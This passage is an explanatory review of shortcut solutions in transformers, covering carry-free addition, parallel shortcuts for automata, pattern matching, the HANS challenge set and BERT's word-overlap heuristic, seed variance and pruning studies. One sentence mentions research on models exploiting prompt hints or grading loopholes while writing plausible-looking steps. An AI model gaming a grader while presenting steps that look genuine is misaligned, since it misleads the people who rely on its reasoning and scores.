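# Shortcut solutions that transformers learn in compositional and reasoning tasks

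## What a shortcut is and why a high test score can hide one

A transformer, the standard neural network design for language models, often gets right answers by a different procedure from the one its task seems to call for. Researchers call such a procedure a shortcut. Some shortcuts are rules of thumb that work on most test questions and fail on the rest, while others are exact and quicker than the textbook method. Researchers usually judge a network by its answers, and very different procedures can give the same answers, so it is hard to tell which kind of shortcut a network has learned, or whether it has learned one at all.

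### How a transformer works

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or, in much of the work on arithmetic, single digits. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the two main parts of a layer, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention mixes information across positions by computing a new vector at each position as a weighted sum of vectors from other positions, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. The feed-forward network then changes each position's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. A language model might have 12 to 96 or more of these layers.

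A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is. One with 12 layers does 12 rounds of mixing whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. An older design, the recurrent neural network, reads one token at a time and updates a running state, so a longer input automatically gets more steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that inputs can run to thousands of tokens while the network can have as few as six layers. If a task seems to need a thousand steps in a row, a single pass through such a network cannot give each step its own layer. The network must then either fail or use a cleverer or less careful method than taking the steps one by one.

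Most language models first learn to predict words in a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually for one task. A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought (or "scratchpad" in older papers). The model runs through its layers again for each token it writes, and later passes can use what earlier ones produced, so chain of thought partly lifts the limit on the number of computation steps.

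### Same answers, different procedures

A function, in the mathematical sense, just pairs each input with an output. A procedure is the sequence of intermediate results by which a system gets from the input to the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives the example of "add one" and "add two, then subtract one". These are different rules, but they give the same value for every number, so nobody can tell them apart from the inputs and outputs alone.

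For anyone who only wants answers, the choice between two procedures matters when they agree on some inputs and differ on others. Suppose a network trains on two-digit sums in which no column adds up to ten or more, so nothing needs carrying. Ordinary addition fits these sums, and so does adding each column separately and ignoring carries. Both methods give 23 + 45 = 68. On 27 + 48, the right answer is 75, but the carry-free method gives 65 because it adds 7 + 8 to get 15, writes the 5, drops the 1, and then adds 2 + 4 to get 6.

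There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and 1,980 of them need no carry. In the usual setup, we might train the network on 1,500 of these 1,980 pairs and test it on the other 480. Both ordinary addition and the carry-free method would score 480 out of 480, and no test drawn from the 1,980 pairs can distinguish them. A perfect score still looks like decent evidence that the network can add, because the test sums are new to it and it can't have memorised the answers. A test drawn from all 8,100 pairs would distinguish the two methods, since the carry-free method gets only about 24% of those right.

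Test inputs are in-distribution if they are drawn in the same way as the training inputs, and out-of-distribution if they are drawn differently. Machine learning researchers usually shuffle the available data and hold some of it back for testing, which makes the test in-distribution. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why this can be a problem by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all fit these pictures, so the training data gave the network no reason to prefer shape. The network learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when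 the researchers moved the shapes.

Children do this too. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) drew on thousands of pupils' subtraction tests and found that most systematic errors came from a slightly wrong version of the correct procedure. Some pupils, for example, borrow in every column, whether or not they need to. Brown and VanLehn cite Young and O'Shea's suggestion that this could come from a run of examples in which borrowing was always necessary, the opposite of the carry-free training set. They credited a pupil with a faulty procedure only if it reproduced the pupil's answers to the whole test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. That standard is worth applying to networks. If a network answers 65 to 27 + 48, that is some evidence that it uses the carry-free method, whereas an answer of 71 shows only that it made an error.

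### Addition in real networks

Something close to this artificial example has happened. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained the Neural GPU, a network that is not a transformer and applies its layers more times to longer inputs. Their addition models got more than 99% of random sums exactly right on numbers far longer than any in training, but failed on sums in which a carry has to travel across many digits.

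Random tests had almost no chance of revealing this. For a carry to pass through a column of decimal digits, the two digits must sum to exactly nine, which happens one time in ten. Each further column therefore makes the carry ten times rarer, and most of the decimal models stopped working reliably after about six columns. In binary, each column halves the chance, so a carry of 20 places comes up about once in a million. Adding examples with long carries to the training data only increased the length at which models failed. Models trained on such examples with 20-digit numbers could usually handle a carry of 20 places but not one of 30.

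Price and colleagues also trained the decimal adder 1,121 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. For each model, they recorded the carry length at which it began to fail more than half the time. This length was seven to nine digits for 94% of the models, at least 33 for nearly all the rest, and 112 for the best one. So the training data did not determine how long a carry the learned procedure could handle, and a test on random sums would hardly have distinguished the good runs from the bad ones.

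Transformers show a related weakness in addition. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024), a study of small addition models, sorts three-digit sums into five groups by where the carries fall, with carry-free sums as one group. Sorting sums by their carries can show where a model fails. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that when models went beyond their training lengths to 20-digit sums, almost all the failures came on sums with at least three carries, including two in a row. The wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly at the front of the number.

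In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) followed small transformers as they learned to add four numbers of up to three digits. People add from the units upward because carries move in that direction. The models learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, even when the answers were written backwards, with the units first. Zhao and colleagues attribute this order to correlations in the data. The hundreds digit of a single input number helps predict the thousands digit of the sum, but no input digit on its own helps predict the sum's lower digits. An input digit helps predict the answer digit in the same place only when the carry from that place into the next higher one is also known. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the models failed to learn the lower digits at all.

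This is good evidence about the order of learning but weaker evidence about the procedure in the finished network. A network could in principle learn the digits in one order and compute them in another, and Zhao and colleagues did not examine its internal computations. Their sorting experiment is more directly relevant to test scores. A model that had learned to sort four numbers made errors on 1.7% of ordinary test examples. On examples built so that two comparisons between digits pointed in opposite directions, it scrambled the digits of two numbers 6.6% of the time, against 3.6% when the comparisons agreed. They also gave ten open language models word problems with one to six extra clauses, each adding a number to the total, and all ten became less accurate as the number of clauses increased. This result is suggestive at best, since longer sums give any method more chances to make a mistake.

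### Three meanings of "shortcut"

The carry-free method is a *statistical shortcut*, a rule that gives right answers on most training examples but is not valid in general. Geirhos and colleagues use the term in this sense, defining shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives a well-known example in language. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and every word of the second sentence appears in the first. A network that answers "yes" whenever the words overlap gets this right, but it also wrongly answers "yes" when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". Word overlap is a heuristic, meaning a simple, fallible rule based on a few features of the input.

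Whether a solution counts as a shortcut is partly a matter of judgement. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". For example, the carry-free method would be adequate for someone who only wanted carry-free sums.

A *parallel shortcut*, by contrast, is an exact or nearly exact way to compute a sequential process in far fewer layers than the process has steps. For example, suppose a lamp is initially off, a button switches it on or off, and a record shows whether somebody pressed the button at each of a thousand moments. To find out whether the lamp ends up on, one could follow it through all thousand moments, or count the presses and check whether the total is odd. Attention can count the presses by summing over all positions at once, so a single transformer layer is enough.

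Liu and colleagues define shortcuts precisely for semiautomata, which are machines with a finite set of states and a rule for moving between them. They consider one network for each input length *T*, which must give the correct state at every step for every input of that length. The networks form a shortcut if their depth is *o(T)*, which means that depth divided by *T* shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. Liu and colleagues also look for networks whose width grows no faster than a polynomial in *T* and the size of the machine, which rules out storing every possible input in a table.

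By this definition a parallel shortcut makes no mistakes, so a shortcut is not always a fault. Counting the presses is a good way to find the state of the lamp, and arguably a better one. But Liu and colleagues say that a partly learned parallel shortcut can also be a statistical one. For example, a network might learn to count but learn "odd" and "even" only for the totals that came up in training. It would then do well on ordinary tests and fail on a record with an unusually high number of presses.

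The third sense is *pattern matching*. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a form of shortcut learning, and *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines it precisely as generalising only by swapping input fragments that behaved alike in training. For example, if a training set of three-number sums contains 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 and 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, then "2 + 5" and "3 + 4" have behaved alike. If it also contains 2 + 5 + 6 = 13, a learner can swap one fragment for the other and answer 13 to 3 + 4 + 6 without adding anything. Chang and colleagues call the set of inputs that such swaps can reach the coverage of the training data. Pattern matching can be entirely right on inputs within the coverage, but it has no basis for answering any others.

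Some recent papers use "shortcut" in another sense. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses "shortcut reasoning" for cases where a model exploits a hint in the prompt or a loophole in the grading while writing out plausible-looking steps. That is a separate subject, closer to cheating than to choosing between two ways of adding.

### Compositional tasks and the kinds of evidence

Most of the research on these questions uses compositional tasks, in which a solver has to break a problem into sub-steps and combine their results into one answer. Long multiplication is an example, and Dziri and colleagues draw such problems as computation graphs, with values as nodes and operations as links. These tasks are useful here because the expected procedure is known in detail, but the results depend heavily on how the problems are split between training and test. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization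 in Transformers* (2026) finds that, depending on the split, models that answer directly, without written steps, score anywhere from almost nothing to 70–100% on combinations of just two functions. Scores for models that write out their steps vary less, but still considerably, so a single accuracy figure for "composition" means little without the details of the split.

Researchers have used several methods to get better evidence. A challenge set consists of test examples on which a suspected heuristic gives the wrong answer. For addition, it would contain only sums that need a carry. McCoy and colleagues built one, HANS, for the word-overlap heuristic. When a model fails such a test, researchers can retrain it with some carrying sums added to the data, or prune parts of the network, and see whether the bad rule goes away. Proofs establish what a network of a given depth could compute, regardless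 of what it learns. Training experiments show which of the possible procedures a network learns on a task that the researchers fully understand.

Researchers can also compare a model's right answers with its training data to check whether they are mostly for problems whose pieces occurred in training. They can also design controlled tasks that can be solved in only one way. Chang and colleagues assigned their functions' outputs at random so that a model could not use laws of arithmetic, such as the fact that order does not matter in a sum. Finally, researchers can reverse engineer the trained network by reading or replacing its intermediate values. For addition, they would look for the carry.

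Finally, researchers observe pretrained language models, the systems people actually use. These are the hardest to draw conclusions from because researchers rarely control what the models were trained on. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this work, nevertheless concludes that language models frequently answer multi-step questions through a direct association between question and answer, without computing the intermediate steps.

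## Challenge sets: sentence pairs on which word overlap gives the wrong answer

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and usually chooses one of three labels: "entailment" if the premise implies that the hypothesis is true, "contradiction" if it implies that the hypothesis is false, and "neutral" if it does neither. MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a standard crowdsourced dataset for the task, has 392,702 training pairs. By 2019, networks were doing well on it. BERT, a transformer that Google had pretrained on a large body of text, labeled 84% of the test pairs correctly after fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues suspected that crude rules about shared words explained much of this success, and built the HANS challenge set to test this.

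### Three heuristics and the data that favour them

They tested for three heuristics. Each is a condition on the hypothesis that leads to the answer "entailment":

- **Lexical overlap:** every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. This goes wrong on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
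- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. This goes wrong on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

The three conditions are nested, so any pair that meets the constituent condition also meets the other two. A complete clause is always an unbroken stretch of words, and the words in an unbroken stretch all come from the premise. But a pair can meet the other two conditions without meeting the constituent condition, as in the dancing example, where "the actor danced" is not a grammatical unit of the premise because "the actor" belongs with "near". A network that used only the constituent heuristic would get that pair right, while one that used plain word overlap would get all three examples wrong.

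The MNLI training data favours all three heuristics. It has 2,158 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise and the label is entailment, and only 261 with full overlap and a different label. The imbalance is greater for subsequences (1,274 to 72) and constituents (1,004 to 58). In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can get these right by keeping the overlap heuristic and adding another crude rule, that a dropped negation means contradiction. That leaves 128 exceptions the added rule does not cover, or about one in 3,000 training pairs.

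Networks probably learn to link word overlap with entailment because partial overlap is a much more common clue than complete overlap, which occurs in only 0.6% of MNLI pairs. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) measured such clues in a balanced sample of 5,000 MNLI pairs. When the two sentences shared more than half the words of the shorter one, the label was entailment 54% of the time, compared with about a third in the whole sample. About 39% of the entailment pairs met this condition. Overlap is therefore weak evidence of entailment in a large part of MNLI and strong evidence in the few pairs where it is complete.

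### How four networks did on HANS

HANS contains 30 templates, ten for each heuristic. Of each ten, five produce pairs on which the heuristic is right and five produce pairs on which it is wrong. McCoy and colleagues filled in each template 1,000 times with different words to make 30,000 pairs. They kept the heuristics as separate as possible, so the hypothesis in a lexical overlap pair is never an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the hypothesis in a subsequence pair is never a constituent of the premise.

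They also ruled out two other explanations for right or wrong answers. A network could reject "The book read the student" because it is absurd, so they chose nouns and verbs that make sense in every combination the templates allow. A network could also fail on "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" because its training data contained "believed" only with a direct object, as in "I believed the man", so they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction.

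Four networks were trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. DA ignores word order, ESIM is a recurrent network that reads the words in sequence, SPINN works from a diagram of each sentence's grammar, and BERT is the only transformer.

| Network | MNLI test | HANS, heuristic right | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
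| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models labelled nearly every sentence pair in HANS "entailment". BERT did a little better than the others, but its accuracy varied widely by sentence type. It got 39% right on conjunctions such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not imply "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% on simple swaps of subject and object. A conditional such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" implies neither of its halves. On pairs like this, BERT got 49% right when the second sentence was "The doctor resigned" and 0% when it was "The lawyer danced".

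People also find HANS harder than MNLI, but crowd workers' errors on it were very different from the networks' errors. The 95 crowd workers who passed every one of the very easy control questions (another 105 failed at least one) got 76% right on a sample of HANS, while workers from the same platform had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97% on HANS. The crowd workers got 75% right when the answer was entailment and 77% when it was not, so word overlap is unlikely to have misled them much.

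### Retraining with the missing examples

McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the networks failed because of their design or because of their training data. They retrained them on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates, an addition of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, so its design had not been the obstacle. ESIM scored at least 99% on every part, and SPINN at least 90%. DA was limited by its design, which ignores word order, and as expected it scored only 26% on the lexical overlap pairs where the heuristic is wrong. BERT's accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, rising from 84.1% to 84.4%.

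A perfect score after this training could still mean that BERT had memorised the right answer for each template. To check, the researchers ran five further experiments, each time leaving six of the 30 templates out of training and testing on those six. Some of what BERT learned carried over. When subject-object swaps were left out of training, it still got all of them right. It also got 84% right on sentences that open with adverbs like "probably", which leave the matter open, and 96% on sentences that open with adverbs like "certainly", which do not.

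The results for passives were very different. In one experiment, the training data included passives with a false conclusion, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers", but none with a true conclusion. BERT then scored 0% on passives with a true conclusion, although it had got all of them right before any retraining. When the training data instead included only passives with a true conclusion, it scored 0% on those with a false one. Apparently BERT learned to give every passive whichever answer the training data contained. This new heuristic replaced the old one, and a test drawn from the same templates as the new training data would not have revealed it.

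The researchers also tested BERT on pairs from outside HANS in which the hypothesis reverses a comparison, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" and "the dog is not more nasty than the cat". Where the answer was not entailment, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on short pairs, but only from 26% to 33% on long pairs. BERT had therefore learned something more general than the HANS templates, but not a procedure that works on sentences of any length.

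### Do the failures show that BERT uses word overlap?

BERT scored 0% on 1,000 subject-object swaps. Working out who did what to whom would have given the right answers, so BERT did not use that procedure on these pairs. It may still have had the necessary information, because Goldberg found in 2019 that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had this information but that MNLI did not make clear how it relates to entailment.

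It is harder to tell which procedure BERT does use, because each HANS question has only one possible wrong answer, and every rule that yields "entailment" fits it equally well. When Brown and VanLehn diagnosed faulty subtraction, they could check a suspected procedure against the exact digits of a pupil's wrong answers.

The simplest such rule is to answer "entailment" to everything. BERT's MNLI score shows that it does not do this in general, but sentences like "The senator near the lawyer danced" differ somewhat from those in MNLI, and a network might give the same answer whenever the input is unfamiliar. HANS alone cannot rule this out, because the words overlap completely in all 30,000 pairs. A further test would need similar sentences with less overlap, to see whether the answers change.

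*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tests two versions of BERT on HANS. The first, fine-tuned on MNLI in the usual way, answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the pairs and scored 52%. The second, which also received a graph of each sentence's meaning written out as text, answered "non-entailment" on 86.6% and scored 47%. The two models leaned strongly towards opposite answers, but their overall scores were similar. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the heuristic is right and pairs where it is wrong, as McCoy and colleagues did, is much more informative.

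Merging labels is another possible problem. HANS has only two labels, because it was often unclear whether a pair was neutral or a contradiction, and the researchers counted either of those answers as "non-entailment". A network that gave entailment a probability of 40% and each of the others 30% would have "entailment" as its top answer, even though it put 60% on the alternatives. In practice this made little difference, because the networks nearly always put more than half of the probability on a single label. When the researchers merged the labels before training instead, BERT still got only 4%, 2% and 20% right on the three kinds of pair where the heuristics are wrong.

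The uneven results are a more serious problem for the claim that BERT uses the named heuristic. A network that always went by word overlap would score 0% on all 15 templates where overlap misleads. BERT scored 0% on only four of them, and between 1% and about 50% on the rest. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn a broad heuristic with exceptions for special cases. The conditional sentences fit this idea fairly well. BERT answered "entailment" to every sentence like "Because the banker ran, …", where the banker did run, but to only about half of those with "if" or "unless", so it must have been using the first word to some extent.

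BERT correctly labeled 39% of the conjunction pairs where the answer was non-entailment, but it also gave that answer to 23% of the conjunction pairs where the hypothesis did follow. Some of its apparent skill was therefore a greater tendency to answer "non-entailment" when a sentence contained "and".

Networks can also fail on changed examples for reasons unrelated to word overlap. *MERGE* (2025) replaces expressions in existing inference pairs while keeping the usual surface clues in place, and reports that both fine-tuned networks and large language models still generalised poorly. Reliance on overlap cannot fully explain these failures, because a network that relied on it would have had the same clues as before.

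More direct evidence comes from changing the overlap and measuring how the answer changes. Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, reword MNLI pairs so that they shared fewer words but kept the same relation. A second language model checked the relation without seeing the intended label. The rewording lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on how they measured overlap. So overlap affects the answers even on ordinary MNLI sentences. The true effect may be smaller, since rewording also changes other things, and a human reviewer judged that only 45 of 50 edited inference pairs had clearly kept their label. Even the full 15 points is much less than one would expect if BERT relied on overlap alone.

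The same study compares BERT with RoBERTa, a transformer of the same basic design with more extensive pretraining. Rewording made RoBERTa less likely to answer "entailment" too. Yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, it got 81% right on the lexical overlap pairs where the heuristic is wrong, while BERT averaged 10% (with large differences between fine-tuning runs). RoBERTa did worse on subsequences (30%) and constituents (41%). A network can evidently count overlap as evidence for entailment and still give the right answer in most cases where the word order points the other way, so a good score on HANS does not rule out an influence from overlap. Nor does a low score show that overlap is the only influence.

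### Word overlap in models of 2025 and 2026

Much larger models can still acquire the heuristic from their training data. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on MNLI and then on similar pairs that another copy of the model had written. They expected the synthetic pairs to strengthen the heuristic. Complete overlap occurred in 3.9% of the synthetic entailment pairs, compared with 1.6% of those in MNLI, but accuracy on HANS did not consistently fall.

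Training on synthetic data selected so that every entailment pair had complete word overlap, and no other pair did, reduced accuracy towards zero on the HANS pairs where overlap misleads. This is good evidence that training data can cause models to learn the heuristic, although no ordinary dataset is as biased as this one.

Large models can also score poorly on HANS. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned open models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 128 MNLI examples. The models scored between 51% and 62% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. These are overall scores, so we can't tell from them whether the errors were mostly wrong "entailment" answers.

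Passing one challenge set is weak evidence that a model would pass another. The researchers followed each model's scores on several such sets during fine-tuning and subtracted the scores that its ordinary test score would predict. In some models, doing better than expected on one set went with doing better than expected on another, but in other models the same two sets were negatively related. One OPT model trained on SNLI, another inference dataset, scored 86% on MNLI, 59% on HANS and 50% on PAWS, which also consists of sentence pairs with many shared words.

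Models that answer from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MNLI, do considerably better. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4o got 82% of HANS right when asked for a yes or no answer. Crowd workers scored 76% and linguists 97%, though the people answered only a sample. Adding the meaning graphs to the prompt made GPT-4o answer "no" more often on both datasets, with 1,759 more "no" answers on HANS. This raised its HANS score to 87% but cut its MNLI accuracy from 91% to 75%.

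The researchers take this as a sign that the graphs exaggerate small differences in wording. A five-point gain on 30,000 pairs is about 1,500 more correct answers, so well over a thousand of GPT-4o's errors without the graphs must have been wrong "yes" answers. Relying on word overlap would produce these errors, but so would a general tendency to answer "yes".

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. HANS is also becoming less useful as a test because it has been public since 2019, and newer models' pretraining data may include it. Boglioni and colleagues tried to check their own models for this, but the results were mostly inconclusive. In *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025), a 14-billion-parameter model scored between 51% and 99.6% on HANS, depending on the training method. The highest score came from a method that deliberately drew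 some of its training data from HANS itself. As with the retrained BERT, the model might have reached that score by learning the templates.

Word overlap still helps predict the label in newer datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a test of a rule based only on overlap, which predicts "entailment" if overlap is high, "contradiction" if it is middling and "neutral" if it is low. Before filtering, this rule scored 57% on weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy. Filtering lowered the score to 40% on the hard part of the dataset but only to 54% on the normal part, where a model could still gain a fair amount from overlap.

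It is less clear whether current models rely on word overlap, because most of the evidence is indirect. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) finds that Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, tended to do worse on inference pairs with metaphors when the sentences shared fewer words. But the model also did worse on longer sentences, and heavily reworded pairs may simply be harder to judge.

*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven open models on inferences from "was doing" to "did". Most of them did badly when the premise described an unfinished task. For example, if a storm destroyed a building's frame before the roof was on, they tended to conclude that the builder had built the building. The paper suggests two possible causes, word overlap and a bias towards assuming that actions reach their goals. The errors fit both, so they can't show which is responsible.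 "Entailment" answers on HANS have the same problem.

Word overlap also affects how current models represent sentences. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined the vectors that Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and several other models compute for whole sentences. It used sets of three: a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. If the vectors reflected meaning, those of the sentence and its paraphrase should be the closest pair, but often they were not. The problem was smaller in the later layers but did not disappear.

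Even models trained specifically to judge similarity of meaning had trouble when sentences differed only in an attribute, such as a colour, or in who did what to whom. However, these tests measured the distance between vectors, not the models' answers to inference questions. Two vectors can be close and still differ in a way that later computation uses.

Models can also rely on plausibility instead of grammar. HANS excluded implausible sentences, but *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) deliberately includes them among its sentences with nested clauses. At the deepest nesting, Anthropic's Claude got 81% of easy questions right for plausible sentences and 43% for implausible ones when it answered directly. When it could reason in writing first, the scores rose to about 95% and 92%. On hard questions about the most deeply nested sentences, models still got only about 60% right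 with reasoning. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences than on the implausible ones, so written reasoning does not reduce the reliance on plausibility in every model.

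## Retraining and pruning: where the overlap heuristic sits in the network

The HANS score of a fine-tuned BERT depends heavily on chance. To measure this effect, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times with the same pretrained weights, data and settings. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the classifier, the small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels.

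### One hundred copies of BERT

The 100 networks scored similarly on MNLI examples held back from training, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

The networks' HANS scores varied widely. On pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, the worst network scored 5% and the best 55%. On subject-object swaps alone, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19%. On pairs such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" and "The artists saw the manager", they ranged from 4% to 76%. But every network did badly on passives with a false conclusion, where none got more than 4% right.

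Architecture, training data and test score together therefore do not determine which procedure a network learns. If these networks had all learned the same procedure, they would have given the same answers, but they often disagreed. A HANS score from one run is also weak evidence about BERT in general. The BERT in the original HANS study scored 16% on the misleading overlap pairs, well below the average of 28% here. Even a few runs may not be enough, because the low average that Ravuru and Srivastava found for BERT on these pairs came from three runs with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

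McCoy and colleagues suspected that the networks would have varied even more if their pretraining had differed too. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested a similar idea on small six-layer transformers. They pretrained 278 of these networks, changing only the random seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two cities are. They then fine-tuned each network to work out the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test examples mixed cities from the two groups.

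The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed. Yang and Park also trained two low-accuracy networks to imitate a high-accuracy one. Imitating its outputs on the pretraining text left their accuracy on mixed questions at about 7%, while imitating its internal vectors at the fifth layer raised it to 27–28%. These are tiny networks on an artificial task, but copying internal vectors also helped in two real language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

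### Separate low-loss regions

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. If every possible setting of the weights is a point on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground, training moves downhill into a valley. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the map has many equally good valleys and that the one a run ends up in depends on chance.

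Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same 100 networks to see whether they shared a valley. They took two networks, A and B, and mixed their weights in changing proportions:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two networks' weights, and α goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each mixture is a network whose weights lie on the straight line between θ_A and θ_B. If the loss stays low along the whole line, the two networks are in the same low-loss region. If it rises in the middle, a region of higher loss separates them along that line.

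The five networks that did best on the misleading overlap pairs were well connected to one another, as were the five that did worst, but ridges separated the best from the worst. Grouping all 100 networks by the ridges between them produced one group of 88 and one of 12. The group of 88 averaged 30.1% on the misleading overlap pairs and 84.4% on MNLI, while the group of 12 averaged 9.6% and 83.9%. The researchers measured the ridges using only MNLI examples, so they found a sign of the difference in ordinary data even though the two groups' MNLI scores were close.

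Juneja and colleagues call the larger group "generalizing", though its 30% accuracy is still worse than guessing. They describe the 12 networks as ignoring word order and the 88 as using rules about grammatical units, including the constituent heuristic. As evidence, they note that networks doing well on the misleading constituent pairs tended to be among the 12. But a network that relied only on shared words would get those pairs wrong too, so the names of the heuristics fit these networks only loosely.

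Loss rises along the straight line between the two groups of networks, but a curved path with nearly constant loss still connects them. Networks fine-tuned from RoBERTa showed no clear groups. With BERT, the groups mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the classifier by itself before fine-tuning the whole network.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where the runs diverge. They joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tested the result on MNLI. Joins in the first three-quarters of the network barely reduced accuracy, even when one network was among the ten best on the overlap pairs and the other among the ten worst. Later joins reduced accuracy significantly when the two networks came from different groups, but hardly at all when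 they came from the same group. The runs apparently built similar features in their early layers and used them differently near the end.

### Pruning a single network

Pruning removes parts of a trained network, and what remains is a subnetwork. Structured pruning removes whole components, such as attention heads, instead of individual weights. An attention head is one of several units in a layer that each carry out attention separately, and the version of BERT used here has 144 of them, 12 in each of 12 layers. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, pruned a BERT that they had fine-tuned on MNLI. Their method works as follows:

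1. Freeze the network's weights, so that pruning cannot teach it anything new by changing them.
2. Give every attention head and every feed-forward layer a number between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep).
3. Replace the output of a removed component with its average output over the training data. This disturbs the rest of the network less than replacing it with zeros.
4. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent, the method that also trains networks, so that the subnetwork's predictions stay close to the full network's. A penalty pushes the share of removed components towards a target, called the sparsity.
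5. Round each number to 0 or 1 and test the subnetwork.

They did this with 12 random seeds at each of two sparsities. At 50% sparsity, all 12 subnetworks stayed within 3% of the full model on MNLI. But on sentences like "If the artist slept, the actor ran", their scores ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, and some beat the full network's 33.0%. The subnetworks also had different strengths. One scored 50.2% on these conditionals and 19.5% on subject-object swaps, while another scored 18.0% on the conditionals and 41.4% on the swaps.

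At 70% sparsity, the subnetworks still got 74–76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on the misleading HANS pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues say the subnetworks behave as pure heuristics, which fairly describes their HANS answers. But word overlap alone could hardly give 75% on MNLI, so the subnetworks must use other cues as well.

Treating a subnetwork as a simplified picture of the full network is also risky. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) examined transformers simplified in other ways, such as by compressing their internal vectors. The simplified versions matched the originals better on in-distribution tests than on out-of-distribution ones, where either version sometimes generalised when the other failed.

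### Competing subnetworks or a shared core

There are two rival explanations of how one network can contain subnetworks that behave so differently. According to the first, a network starts with several subnetworks, each with its own solution, and training eventually settles on one. The idea comes from research on grokking, in which a network first fits its training data without generalising, then suddenly generalises after much more training.

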